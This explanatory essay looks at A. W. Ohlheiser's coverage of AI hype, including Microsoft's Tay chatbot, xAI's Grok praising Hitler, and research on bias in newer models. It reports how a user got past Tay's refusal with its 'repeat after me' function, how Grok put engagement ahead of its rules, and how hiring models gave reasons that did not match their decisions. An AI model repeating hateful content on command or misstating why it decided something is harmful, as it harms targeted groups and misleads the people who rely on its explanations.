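# A. W. Ohlheiser on AI hype and the technology industry's claims about AI

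## Ohlheiser's reporting and the debate over how journalists cover AI

A. W. Ohlheiser is a journalist who has covered internet culture and technology for the Washington Post, MIT Technology Review and Vox. The two Ohlheiser pieces most relevant to companies' promises about artificial intelligence (AI) are a 2016 report on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, and a 2023 guide to discrimination by AI systems. Ohlheiser has no known essay setting out a general view of AI hype, so any account of that view has to rely on the reporting.

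Ohlheiser's earlier work carries the byline Abby Ohlheiser. Before joining the Washington Post, Ohlheiser was a staff writer at Atlantic Media and US correspondent for the New Humanist, and wrote for Slate and The Revealer, according to a staffing notice from Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. At the Post, Ohlheiser covered internet culture and also worked as a general assignment reporter. In March 2020 Ohlheiser moved to MIT Technology Review, again to cover internet culture. Roush (2023), in *Senior editor Ohlheiser departing MIT Tech Review*, reported that Ohlheiser was leaving the magazine to freelance. The Vox work followed, under the byline A. W. Ohlheiser. It includes the discrimination guide, which Capital B, a nonprofit newsroom that reports for Black communities, produced with Vox.

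The guide defines the basic terms in plain language. Ohlheiser describes AI as software that can learn, make decisions, complete tasks and solve problems, leaving out the comparison to human reasoning that many definitions make. An algorithm is a set of mathematical instructions that the software follows, like a recipe. Training data is the large collection of examples from which a system learns patterns, such as photographs for a system that recognizes faces or existing writing for one that produces text. Generative AI uses such patterns to make new text, images or sound. A chatbot is a program that converses with its user. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on generative AI, but simpler chatbots that choose among scripted answers are much older.

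### What counts as hype

AI hype is promotion or coverage that credits an AI system with more ability, reliability or benefit than the evidence supports. Writers differ on what counts as hype. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, define hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't or won't. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, uses a stricter definition that includes any claim about performance or capability that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Thais defines empirical support as well-designed, reproducible research whose results hold outside the original experiment and are described in words that match what the researchers measured.

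These definitions treat untested claims differently. Under the first, such a claim is hype only if it turns out to be false, while under the second it is hype as soon as the company makes it, even if the product later delivers. The second is probably more useful to a reporter on deadline, who can ask what evidence exists today but can't wait to find out whether the claim is true.

In 2015 Elon Musk of Tesla called self-driving cars an almost solved problem. Two years later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the industry could realize the vision of self-driving cars "right now". Thais counts both statements as hype. Driverless taxis did begin to carry paying passengers in some American cities, but only years after Huang's statement.

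Justified claims tend to be duller. One example is "This model achieved high accuracy on MMLU", a multiple-choice test that researchers use to compare language models. Anyone with access to the model can rerun the test. Someone who cites the same score to announce that the model understands language is claiming more than the test measured. Molly White, a newsletter writer known for criticism of cryptocurrency, makes a similar distinction in *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* White grants that the tools "can be handy for some things", but sees a wide gap between that and the grander claims, and doubts that a modestly useful tool justifies the harm.

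Some inflated claims are honest mistakes. A team can train a disease-prediction tool on medical images from one hospital, get excellent results, and only later discover that it does poorly on images from another. Thais says a main source of hype is that developers build systems in tidy research settings, then release them into messier ones without enough testing. No amount of engineering can fix some other products, because they attempt something the data cannot support at all, such as judging from a person's face or voice whether that person is a criminal.

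Thais cites figures that put private investment in AI at about $93.5 billion in 2022, some 18 times the 2013 level. Investors expect quick returns, which also rewards researchers and developers who exaggerate how fast and how inventive their work is and play down doubts about its safety. Customers, regulators and outside researchers must then check the claims, often without access to the systems they are supposed to judge. Reporters usually lack that access too.

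### The dispute over press coverage

People disagree about how well reporters do that job. Nielsen (2024), in *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine*, argues that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that reporters often take their claims "at face value in ways that contribute to the hype cycle". This criticism applies to claims about what the technology might do in the future as well as what it does now. Reporters can try out a product that is on sale but not one planned for next year, so they often publish forecasts supported by little except the speaker's standing.

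Part of the explanation, according to Thais, is that some journalists lack the technical background to describe AI precisely even when researchers explain it well, which they don't always do. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described one of their game-playing systems as "superhuman" and as operating "without human knowledge", although people who understood the game had designed the whole system. A reporter who quotes such a description accurately still repeats the exaggeration.

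In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, describes a similar failure in critical coverage. ShotSpotter sells police departments a network of acoustic sensors meant to detect and locate gunfire. In 2012, Karpf recounts, the New York Times placed the system in a wave of technology that was "transforming the way police officers do their jobs" and raised worries about privacy. Both the praise and the worry assumed that the sensors worked. In 2024, the Times reported an audit that found the system was wasting New York officers' time. Police departments had by then spent millions on it. Karpf chose this example with hindsight, so it can't show how often reporters are credulous, but it does show that a reporter can criticize a company's ethics and still accept without question its claims about what its system can do.

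Karpf was replying to Casey Newton, a technology journalist and co-host of the podcast Hard Fork. In a 2024 essay, "The phony comforts of AI skepticism", Newton divided critics into people who think AI is fake and bad and people who think it is real and dangerous. By Karpf's account, Newton argued that evidence cannot change the first group's minds and that the second group is basically right. If Newton is right, the first group's error matters because people who are sure that a technology is fake have little reason to prepare for the harm it can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 was far better than GPT-2, and Newton was frustrated that skeptics who had said AI could handle text but not images, then images but not video, never admitted how fast it was improving. Karpf concedes that this frustration is fair.

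Two of the skeptics, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and technology writer Edward Ongweso, responded before Karpf did. Marcus has long criticized the methods behind today's models. Karpf reports that both found the framing glib and thought their actual arguments, taken seriously, were plainly right. In a follow-up, Newton stood by the original division.

Karpf argues that the division leaves out the position many skeptics hold, that AI is real and is dangerous because it doesn't work as advertised. In Karpf's account, technologies can fail in two ways. A technology that works as intended can spread so widely that it has effects nobody planned for, which is roughly the danger Newton has in mind. Or institutions can build a technology into policing, medicine or the law while its basic flaws remain, as police departments did with ShotSpotter. Reporters who consider only the first danger will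 debate whether society should want a product before anyone has established that it does what the seller promises. Karpf's most alarming example is the armed drones that the defense entrepreneur Palmer Luckey wants AI to control. Besides the question of whether anyone should build them, there is the question of how often they would hit the wrong person, a figure that a company selling drones has little reason to publish.

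The two sides also disagree about whose mistaken predictions deserve patience. Karpf thinks Newton forgives optimists too easily because they are building something and because bluster is normal in fundraising. Karpf would have less patience with more powerful people. A founder with a slide deck can be wrong without doing much harm to anyone else. But when Musk tells the public not to invest in high-speed rail because a better system is coming, Karpf sees this as an attempt to block a competing project rather than a forecast.

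Newton's position has looked stronger on one point since 2024, because AI models have improved a great deal and lists of things they cannot do have become outdated. Karpf credited Marcus for saying that larger models would bring diminishing returns, but OpenAI's GPT-5 was running late at the time, and that credit would be harder to justify now. Missed deadlines are more lasting evidence because later models cannot change them. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. Radiologists were still at work in 2021.

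Blix and Glimmer reject a premise that Newton and Karpf share, that the main question is how well the technology works. They accept that hype is common and that people should correct false claims. But they object that calling something hype is a technical complaint about the gap between a product's sales pitch and its performance, and many of the worst uses of AI don't depend on performance. They discuss "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department program that uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of people whose speech conflicts with government policy. Such a system will flag the wrong people, but they argue that if the aim is to frighten people into silence, errors help because they make everyone fear being flagged.

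Blix and Glimmer similarly argue that employers gain bargaining power over wages by telling staff that AI could replace them, whether or not it could. They also expect AI-assisted tutoring, legal work and therapy to take over large markets without matching the quality of skilled workers, as cheap furniture and fast fashion did.

This is a good objection to a reporter who stops at "it doesn't work". It is weaker when the buyer wanted accuracy. A police department that hoped to find shooters got nothing from ShotSpotter's false alarms, and a sound early test might have saved it the money. Even in the visa case, a wrongly flagged student's lawyer could use a documented error rate. Blix and Glimmer are in effect asking reporters to also cover who wants a system and what for, and a journalist can cover that and the error rate in the same article.

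### Reading a stance from the reporting

None of these writers was discussing Ohlheiser, and a few articles are not enough to place Ohlheiser in one of their camps. The articles do contain narrower evidence, such as which of a company's claims the reporter checks and which the reporter repeats without comment. They also show who responds to the company's claims and whether those sources are independent of it. The best evidence is what the reporter asserts without attribution, because the reporter alone is responsible for those statements. Verbs matter too, since a reporter who writes that a company "pitches" a product as a cure has avoided calling it a cure.

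In *Welcome to TikTok's endless cycle of censorship and mistakes*, written for MIT Technology Review, Ohlheiser (2021) described how users get a platform to correct its moderation, the mix of software and human review that decides which posts and words it allows. One user, Tyler, had made two videos about the bios on TikTok's Marketplace, and each had drawn more than a million views. Ohlheiser states as fact that getting views has for years been one of the more effective ways to push a big platform into fixing something, but is more careful about whether companies broke their rules, writing that they "appear to be breaking their own policies".

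*#SEGGSED*, an academic work on sex, safety and censorship on TikTok, cites the article in describing a recurring sequence. A creator notices that the platform is mishandling a term and posts a video about it, which spreads. A journalist then asks TikTok for an explanation, and the company fixes what it insists was an error and stresses its support for the community concerned. *#SEGGSED* gives the #UnbanIntersex campaign as an example. A different fault had come to light in a similar way a month before Ohlheiser's article. In *TikTokers claim the app added a 'beauty filter' without their permission*, Waite (2021) described a reported bug that slimmed users' faces and couldn't be switched off. Many users learned of it from a video by Tori Dawn, an artist with more than 300,000 followers.

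In that sequence, the story starts with users, and the company explains itself afterward. Nielsen's complaint is about stories in which industry sources speak first. The difference may come from Ohlheiser's beat rather than from a deliberate response to hype. Reporters on internet culture look for stories among people who are already using a product, and often first encounter a system when it has upset those people.

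Other features of an article may have little to do with the reporter's convictions. Editors cut copy and usually write the headlines. The discrimination guide ran in an issue of The Highlight, Vox's magazine section, devoted to discrimination, so its subject isn't evidence that Ohlheiser ranks bias above AI's other faults. A reporter who quotes a critic thinks the criticism is worth printing but may not agree with it. A reporter who hears about moderation software through viral videos can document its failures without learning how common they are, because the software also makes an enormous number of decisions that no one films or complains about.

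## Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and the gap between promise and use

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and two messaging services. Tay wrote like a teenage American girl and was offline within a day. Ohlheiser's Washington Post article *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) covered the failure as it unfolded.

### The launch and the shutdown

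Microsoft presented Tay as research on "conversational understanding". The launch text, reprinted in Ftrain's *Meet Tay*, gave the audience as Americans aged 18 to 24 and promised, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Microsoft researcher Kati London had used nearly the same words in an interview before the release, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi* (Walker, 2016), published by the magazine Reason, quotes the developers' interview at greater length, including the promise that Tay would learn to speak in a way "that's more appropriate and more relevant".

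Microsoft's promotion of Tay was modest by the standards of AI marketing. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reminded readers that such bots were still research projects and might never become products. Microsoft had some grounds for confidence, because 15 million people were already talking to its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce on the social network Weibo. Engineers had trained Tay on anonymized public data and lines written by professional comedians, and they expected it to learn the rest from the people it talked to.

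For the first few hours Tay traded jokes with its followers. Then, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), someone posted a link to Tay's account on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and urged others to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Tay was soon posting slurs, conspiracy theories and praise for Hitler. Microsoft suspended it after 16 hours. By then it had sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), or about 100 a minute. Neff and Nagy (2016), who studied how people interacted with Tay, put the number at more than 93,000. No editorial team could have read the tweets before they went out at that speed, and even if only one in a hundred was offensive, Tay would have posted more than 900 offensive tweets.

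Microsoft gave more than one explanation for Tay's replies. In an emailed statement quoted by Snopes (2016), the company called some of them "inappropriate", connected them to the way some people were talking to the bot, and said it was "making some adjustments". In other statements it blamed a "coordinated effort" and later a "coordinated attack". On March 25, Peter Lee, the vice president in charge of Microsoft's research arm, apologized in the Microsoft blog post *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He promised to keep Tay offline until the company was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. Less than a week later, Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on while working on its programming and had to take it down again.

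### What Ohlheiser reported

Ohlheiser's report first appeared at 10:08 a.m. on March 24, while Microsoft was still deleting tweets. Later updates added Lee's apology, so the final text combines what Ohlheiser observed at the time with the company's considered account.

Near the top of the article, Ohlheiser jokes that Tay was supposed to improve by having "fun, very not-racist conversations with the Internet's upstanding citizens". The joke points to the weak assumption in Microsoft's promise, that a bot that learned more would also talk better. Tay did learn from its users, so the capability claim was true in that sense, but whether it talked better depended on who was teaching it. Ohlheiser adds that Microsoft was "light on specifics" about how the learning would work. Ohlheiser's skepticism came after the failure, when it was much easier to be skeptical. Before the trouble began, The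 Intersect, the Post's internet culture blog, had introduced Tay to readers under the headline "Meet Tay, the creepy-realistic robot who talks just like a teen".

Ohlheiser, crediting Business Insider, writes that many of Tay's most offensive tweets appear to have come from its "repeat after me" function, which let users make the bot post almost anything. BuzzFeed News describes one person who tried to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark. When Tay declined to comment on such issues, the person used the function to get around the refusal.

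But Ohlheiser also found offensive replies that nobody had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay mentioned Hitler in its answer. It also posted two opposite opinions about Caitlyn Jenner. Microsoft could have fixed the dictated tweets by removing one function. A hateful answer to a harmless question was a bigger problem because it meant that something hateful had got into the material Tay used to compose its replies. IEEE Spectrum attributes the Gervais reply to what trolls had taught the bot, which is plausible, though the original training data could also have contributed. Outsiders couldn't check because Microsoft described that data only as "public data", a lack of openness that New America criticizes.

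Ohlheiser also looked for signs that Microsoft's staff had stepped in. Some users had spent hours trying to make Tay endorse Gamergate, an online campaign that harassed women in the video game industry, and in one early reply Tay seemed to agree with them. Later it gave several people almost identical answers condemning Gamergate and supporting equality of the sexes. Ohlheiser inferred from this repetition that the team behind Tay, which included editorial staff, had begun to steer the bot, but hedged with "it appears". The inference is reasonable, but a bot that copies its users might also have picked up a stock phrase from Gamergate's opponents. Some later accounts omit this caution, including *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025), which states as fact that the team edited Tay's tweets. It also describes a protest by users under the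 tag #JusticeForTay.

Ohlheiser quotes two statements by Lee about Microsoft's testing. Lee said the company "stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions" to make conversations with it a positive experience, and he attributed the failure to a "critical oversight". Ohlheiser points out that Lee did not say what Microsoft had overlooked. Without that detail, a reader can't tell whether the tests left out hostile users or included them and missed the problem. The two statements are compatible, and Ohlheiser doesn't accuse Lee of contradicting himself, but Microsoft was asking for credit for its testing while withholding the information needed to judge it.

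The only critic Ohlheiser quotes at any length is Zoe Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of Gamergate. Tay had insulted Quinn at another user's prompting. Quinn wrote that designers who don't ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" have failed. Ohlheiser neither endorses nor disputes this. The report includes no independent AI researcher or bot maker, and it ends with Lee's account of the lessons Microsoft had learned, including that the challenges are "just as much social as they are technical".

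Ohlheiser's language is less careful than the reporting. Ohlheiser calls Tay "she" throughout and describes it as taking "a break" and sounding "frustrated", and the headline calls it a "maniac". Much of this is plainly a joke, but New America objects to headlines of this kind because calling Tay a neo-Nazi suggests a coherent ideology that the program didn't have. Tay could identify "Holocaust" as a noun and associate other words with it without knowing anything about the event. A report that deflates a company's promise can therefore still imply that the product has more of a mind than the company claimed.

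### Trolls or bad design

The blame falls on trolls in the headline and on "the Internet" in the opening sentence. Ohlheiser qualifies this in the body, writing that Tay learned to be offensive "thanks in part" to 4chan users.

Others were already arguing that Microsoft deserved most of the blame. In *Microsoft’s Tay is an Example of Bad Design*, Sinders (2016), who had tested and designed chatbots, explained that developers train such a bot by matching many possible questions to a smaller set of answers. The public then continues the training through the number and kind of questions people ask, so many racist questions make the bot more racist unless its designers have set limits. Microsoft had set some limits by preparing careful answers about Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after New York police put him in a chokehold. According to Sinders, it had done nothing similar for Gamergate,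 rape or domestic violence. This is strong evidence for the view that Tay's design was at fault, since Microsoft had foreseen the problem for at least one sensitive topic and had a method for dealing with it. It also fits Ohlheiser's inference about Gamergate, because staff probably added a prepared answer that was missing at launch and present later.

Walker objected to the word "coordinated". Walker allowed that some of the pranksters may have been working together, but said that people don't need a plan to post offensive things at a chatbot and that outsiders often mistake a spontaneous joke for a conspiracy. The 4chan post is evidence of some organization. BuzzFeed News describes something in between, in which users noticed what others were getting Tay to say and joined in while word spread on 4chan and a similar board, 8chan. Whether the abuse was coordinated matters less than Microsoft's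 wording implied. "Attack" and "vulnerability" come from computer security, where they suggest skilled intruders, but the people who abused the repeating function only had to type a request that Tay was built to follow.

Accounts of Tay's safeguards also differ. The day after the launch, Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft apparently had no automated filters for racist labels and common expletives, but sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity. A better list of banned words would have stopped many of the tweets, but not all. For example, when a user asked whether the Holocaust happened, Tay replied that it was made up, and no word in that reply is offensive by itself.

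Microsoft could have learned from earlier failures. The Post ran a companion history of bots that had gone wrong, which NDTV republished, with three main examples:

- *Bot or Not?* was a 2014 game by Anthony Garvan in which players guessed whether they were chatting with a person or a program. The program reused phrases from earlier players. A handful of them filled it with racist messages, and it greeted Garvan with a slur. Garvan removed the slurs.
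- Coca-Cola's 2015 campaign automatically turned unpleasant tweets into cute pictures made of text. The website Gawker set up a bot that fed it passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, and Coca-Cola's account published several of them.
- An IBM researcher had tried to teach Watson, the company's question-answering system, some slang by loading the whole of Urban Dictionary, a collection of slang that users write themselves. Watson began to swear, and the team deleted the dictionary.

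Garvan's game is the closest match to Tay, since both learned from strangers. Coca-Cola's software did not learn, but it failed in the same way as Tay's "repeat after me" feature. The Post concluded that when a bot will repeat anything, "the trolls will come". The Watson case involved no trolls, so they don't explain every failure. In Microsoft's defense, its similar bots in China and Japan had not caused this kind of trouble. But New America notes that XiaoIce, the Chinese bot, operated where speech is more restricted, so its record was weak evidence of how Tay would do on Twitter. Thais's example of a diagnostic tool that works at one hospital and fails at the next involves the same mistake of assuming that a system that works in one setting will work in another.

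Two years later Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research and AI work, largely accepted the criticism of Tay's design. "We didn't plan for how it was going to perform in the open world", he said in Fortune's *Unmasking A.I.'s Bias Problem* (2018). An internal review had quickly found that the team overlooked basic practices for chatbots, and that nothing limited what Tay could absorb from its users. This account is much more specific about the oversight than Lee's apology. Microsoft released its next bots slowly and monitored them. Tay's American successor, Zo, shut down conversations about politics and religion, but it still called the Koran "very violent" and Windows "spyware".

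Ohlheiser's report therefore gives more support than its headline suggests to the view that Tay's design was to blame. The trolls meant harm, but the details Ohlheiser chose to include, such as the repeating function, the unnamed oversight and Quinn's criticism, are mostly about what Microsoft had built and failed to anticipate. Ohlheiser does not say that the company was mainly at fault, so that conclusion goes beyond the text.

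### Grok and the problem of reliability

In July 2025 another chatbot, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the same social network, by then called X. Musk had announced on a Friday that "We have improved @Grok significantly". By the following Tuesday it was posting antisemitic stereotypes and calling itself "MechaHitler", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). As with Tay, users who saw these posts deliberately prompted worse ones.

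Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives xAI's fuller explanation, which was that an update had restored old instructions for 16 hours. Grok was told not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and stay engaging. xAI said it had run experiments to find which lines were responsible. According to the company, those lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other rules and to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread.

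Not everyone accepted the company's explanation. NPR connected the posts to a different instruction, given to Grok the weekend before, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Engadget reported that some of the replies were unprovoked. The historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanations "easily falsified" in a TechCrunch report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted.

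Microsoft and xAI had both promised improvement, and both released a bot that strangers could influence in public. In its first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it find and fix problems quickly, which is close to Tay's original pitch. The causes were different, though. Users changed Tay by talking to it, and what one person taught it could appear in a reply to someone else. xAI said that its own instructions had changed Grok, and that users influenced it through the posts it was reading. xAI also identified the lines of those instructions that it held responsible, whereas Lee never said what Microsoft's oversight was.

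Models much stronger than Tay still show a milder version of the gap between promise and use. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models from leading companies 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

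Some of that drop occurs because errors accumulate with repeated use. A system that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. A company can therefore give an honest demonstration of a product that will regularly fail people who use it all day. Tay's first few hours of harmless jokes were similarly poor evidence of what its next 90,000 tweets would be like.

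The comparison with Tay is limited. Kelly and colleagues measured whether models answered single questions correctly, not whether they made offensive remarks, and the models weren't learning from the people who tested them. The researchers also built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Nobody was trying to corrupt the models during the test, so Microsoft could have learned little from even a perfect score about how Tay would respond to 4chan users.

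## The 2023 guide to AI discrimination and the promise that AI will correct itself

In 2023, Vox and Capital B published a guide, "AI automated discrimination. Here's how to spot it", that answers questions such as "Have I encountered AI bias?" Capital B's copy has no byline, and Ohlheiser's authorship is unconfirmed, so any conclusion about Ohlheiser's views based on the guide is provisional.

The guide opens by imagining a contest between a computer and a human to see which is more neutral. Ohlheiser expects many people to bet on the computer but calls this the wrong question, because people design and train computers and pass on their own biases. The guide never uses the word "hype", but a company that sells automated hiring or exam software benefits from the belief that machines are neutral without having to make the claim itself.

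### How bias gets into a system

AI bias is an unfair pattern in a system's output that disadvantages some groups of people. The author writes that it becomes discrimination when it turns into decisions or actions. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, explains in the guide that AI systems look for patterns and "will home in on the dominant patterns, whatever they are". Those patterns can come from the training data, the task or the algorithm.

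Most of the guide's explanation concerns training data. A face recognition system trained mostly on photographs of white people may perform poorly on other faces, and captioning software trained without examples of a certain accent may garble it. A system trained on past decisions can also learn the prejudice behind them. Tay was an earlier case of a system learning from flawed human input.

The guide contains little about how a task can introduce bias, but a well-known medical case provides an example. Young and Matthews (2026) recount in *EQUITRIAGE* that a widely used healthcare algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed because its designers used the cost of care as a measure of illness. The health system had spent less on Black patients who were just as ill, so a more accurate forecast of cost would have repeated the mistake. The algorithm itself can also introduce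 bias, since one that minimizes its average error can neglect a small group whose results hardly affect the average.

Hiding an attribute such as sex or race from an AI system often fails to prevent discrimination because other information, known as a proxy, can reveal it. The guide, citing a 2019 Brookings Institution report, gives the example of hiring software that is not given an applicant's gender. If the software was trained on data that favored men, it may still mark down a CV that lists a degree from a women's college.

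The guide discusses software that courts use to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the underlying records contain false convictions and leave out people the police never caught. The records also depend on where the police patrol. Suppose two districts each have 100 offenses in a year, and police record 40 in the first and 20 in the second because they patrol the first more heavily. A model trained on those records will rate the first district twice as risky, although both had the same number of offenses.

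The error can then sustain itself. If the police follow the model and send twice as many patrols to the first district, and recorded offenses rise and fall with patrols, next year's records will again show 40 and 20, and the model's forecast will look perfect. More data of the same kind or a better algorithm won't expose the mistake, because either would only make the model match the records more closely. Someone would need a count that doesn't depend on patrols, such as a survey asking residents whether they have been victims of crime.

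Exam-proctoring software is the guide's best example of a product that failed the people who had to use it. Its makers meant it to enforce academic fairness, and schools relied on it early in the COVID-19 pandemic to watch students for signs of cheating. Some popular programs failed to detect Black faces, and some penalized students without a stable internet connection or a quiet room. Students with disabilities had particular trouble because the software could flag irregular eye movements, pacing or the use of a screen reader as suspicious.

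The guide also describes a study of detectors, programs meant to recognize text written by ChatGPT, which found that they could wrongly flag the work of non-native English speakers. The author offers this as a sign that bias is creeping into generative AI, but it is weak evidence, because the detectors' mistakes are little indication of whether ChatGPT itself treats people unfairly. The guide explains how the harm happens but gives no error rate for any of these systems, so a reader can't tell how common it is.

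### Altman's claim and the replies

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told the news site Rest of World that AI models could become "a force to reduce bias in society". Altman said that early systems reinforced bias, but developers could now explain to a model that they wanted it to be unbiased, and "it's pretty good at that". His prediction about society was too open-ended for anyone to disprove in 2023, but people could have tested his claim about existing models immediately. His quoted remarks include no evidence for that claim.

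Ohlheiser paraphrases Altman as believing that AI systems will eventually fix themselves. This goes further than the quotation, in which Altman credits people with working out the techniques. Ohlheiser then objects, without attributing the objection to an expert, that Altman wants people to "trust the technology to fix itself" while its makers control the repairs. This is the guide's most direct judgment of a company's promise, and it concerns who checks the technology as much as whether the technology will improve.

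Luccioni asks whether AI belongs in medical paperwork at all. Companies were pitching generative AI as a way to relieve doctors of the paperwork that burns them out. Luccioni imagines ChatGPT writing down the wrong prescription and someone dying. Luccioni says no one could be held accountable when an AI tool made a mistake in vital care, and that a company could launch a virtual therapist without any certification. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, told the Guardian that companies would not regulate themselves without outside pressure and called for regulation. Conitzer wants audits and transparency, especially for systems that make important decisions, because many are closed to public scrutiny.

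Ohlheiser put the exchange together from statements Altman and Gebru made to other publications, and the guide includes no answer from Altman to the criticism. But the replies to Altman would apply even if models became less biased than they were in 2023. For example, a patient harmed by a tool that is nearly always right would still need someone to take responsibility.

### Bias in newer models

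Research on hiring gives Altman's prediction some support. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models with an experiment that economists have long run on employers. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States, identical except for a name typical of either Black or white Americans, and asked whether to call the applicant. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in the test from 2023, selected applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. That gap is larger than the 1.6 points found in a field experiment at 108 large American companies.

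None of the 13 later models significantly favored white-sounding names. Nine favored Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results could be due to chance because the researchers tested so many models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

The old bias had disappeared, but a smaller bias in the opposite direction had often replaced it. Gao and colleagues call both unfair. The comparison over time is also weak because it starts from a single model. The researchers suspect that developers changed the models' behavior through later training, but they didn't test this. If they are right, people corrected the models, and it took outsiders to discover that some had been overcorrected.

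Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, also found little or no bias linked to names. They tested four models with 210 résumés for 14 jobs, and included Indian surnames associated with particular castes. But the models' stated reasons often did not match their decisions, so an employer who passes on such a reason to a rejected applicant may be giving an explanation that doesn't fit the outcome.

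Employers can easily remove names from résumés, so a harder test of the guide's argument about proxies is whether bias remains without them. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and added details such as languages, hobbies and volunteer work. The models tested for this identified the intended ethnicity and gender almost perfectly, ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies and activities. Across 18 models, résumés with details associated with Chinese and white men fared better, and asking a model to explain its choice sometimes widened the gaps. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less, but the results still support the guide's women's college example.

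A model can also recognize a group without treating it very differently. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine models on 620 résumés, keeping the listed languages identical. The models could still often infer an applicant's background from the rest of the text, but their scores differed very little between groups. When the models had to choose between two résumés, they appeared to select one group at only 39% of another's rate, but when they were allowed to declare a tie, most did so at least 94% of the time. An audit that forbids ties can therefore create much of the disparity it reports. This can't fully explain what Tan and colleagues found, because they allowed ties and also had models score each résumé separately.

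The medical evidence is less favorable to Altman. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds. With the same clinical details, the models more often recommended advanced scans for high-income patients and no further testing for low-income patients. They also more often sent patients labeled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ toward urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. This extra care can also harm patients, since invasive procedures carry risks and nothing in the cases justified the difference.

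In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews examined triage, in which emergency staff decide how urgently each patient needs care. They changed the patient's gender and first name in thousands of cases based on hospital records. The urgency rating changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the AI model. The model with the highest figure rated the woman and the man as less urgent almost equally often, so it was more unstable than biased against women. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its ratings less often, but it rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man.

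The same researchers found no such pattern in pain treatment. In the larger of two studies in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) made 1,386 comparisons across 17 models, and no difference by race or sex remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. They could not rule out sizable differences in decisions about opioids. The models did disagree with one another. The same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. In that test, the choice of software, which patients don't control, mattered far more than the patient's race.

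Altman claimed, more specifically, that people can tell a model to be unbiased and it will mostly comply. Bhansali (2025) tested whether simple instructions could reduce socioeconomic bias in clinical advice, and found that disparities remained and that models behaved differently. In the triage study, asking for step-by-step reasoning made four of the five models more likely to change their rating when the patient's gender changed.

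Removing information worked better. When Young and Matthews hid name, age and gender from Google's Gemini-3-Flash, the share of changed ratings fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, close to the share that changed when the model rated the same case twice. Its agreement with human triage ratings fell by only 2.3%. With DeepSeek-V3.1, hiding all three removed the tilt against women, but some of it returned when the researchers left age in. Hiding age is awkward, though, because it can be relevant to how sick someone is. In these tests, people reduced the bias by controlling what information the model received, which is closer to Conitzer's proposal than to a model that corrects itself.

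### What better performance leaves open

AI has become much better at some medical work since Luccioni questioned its place there. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal Science in which its AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI (October 2026) reported in "Building Medical Superintelligence" that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

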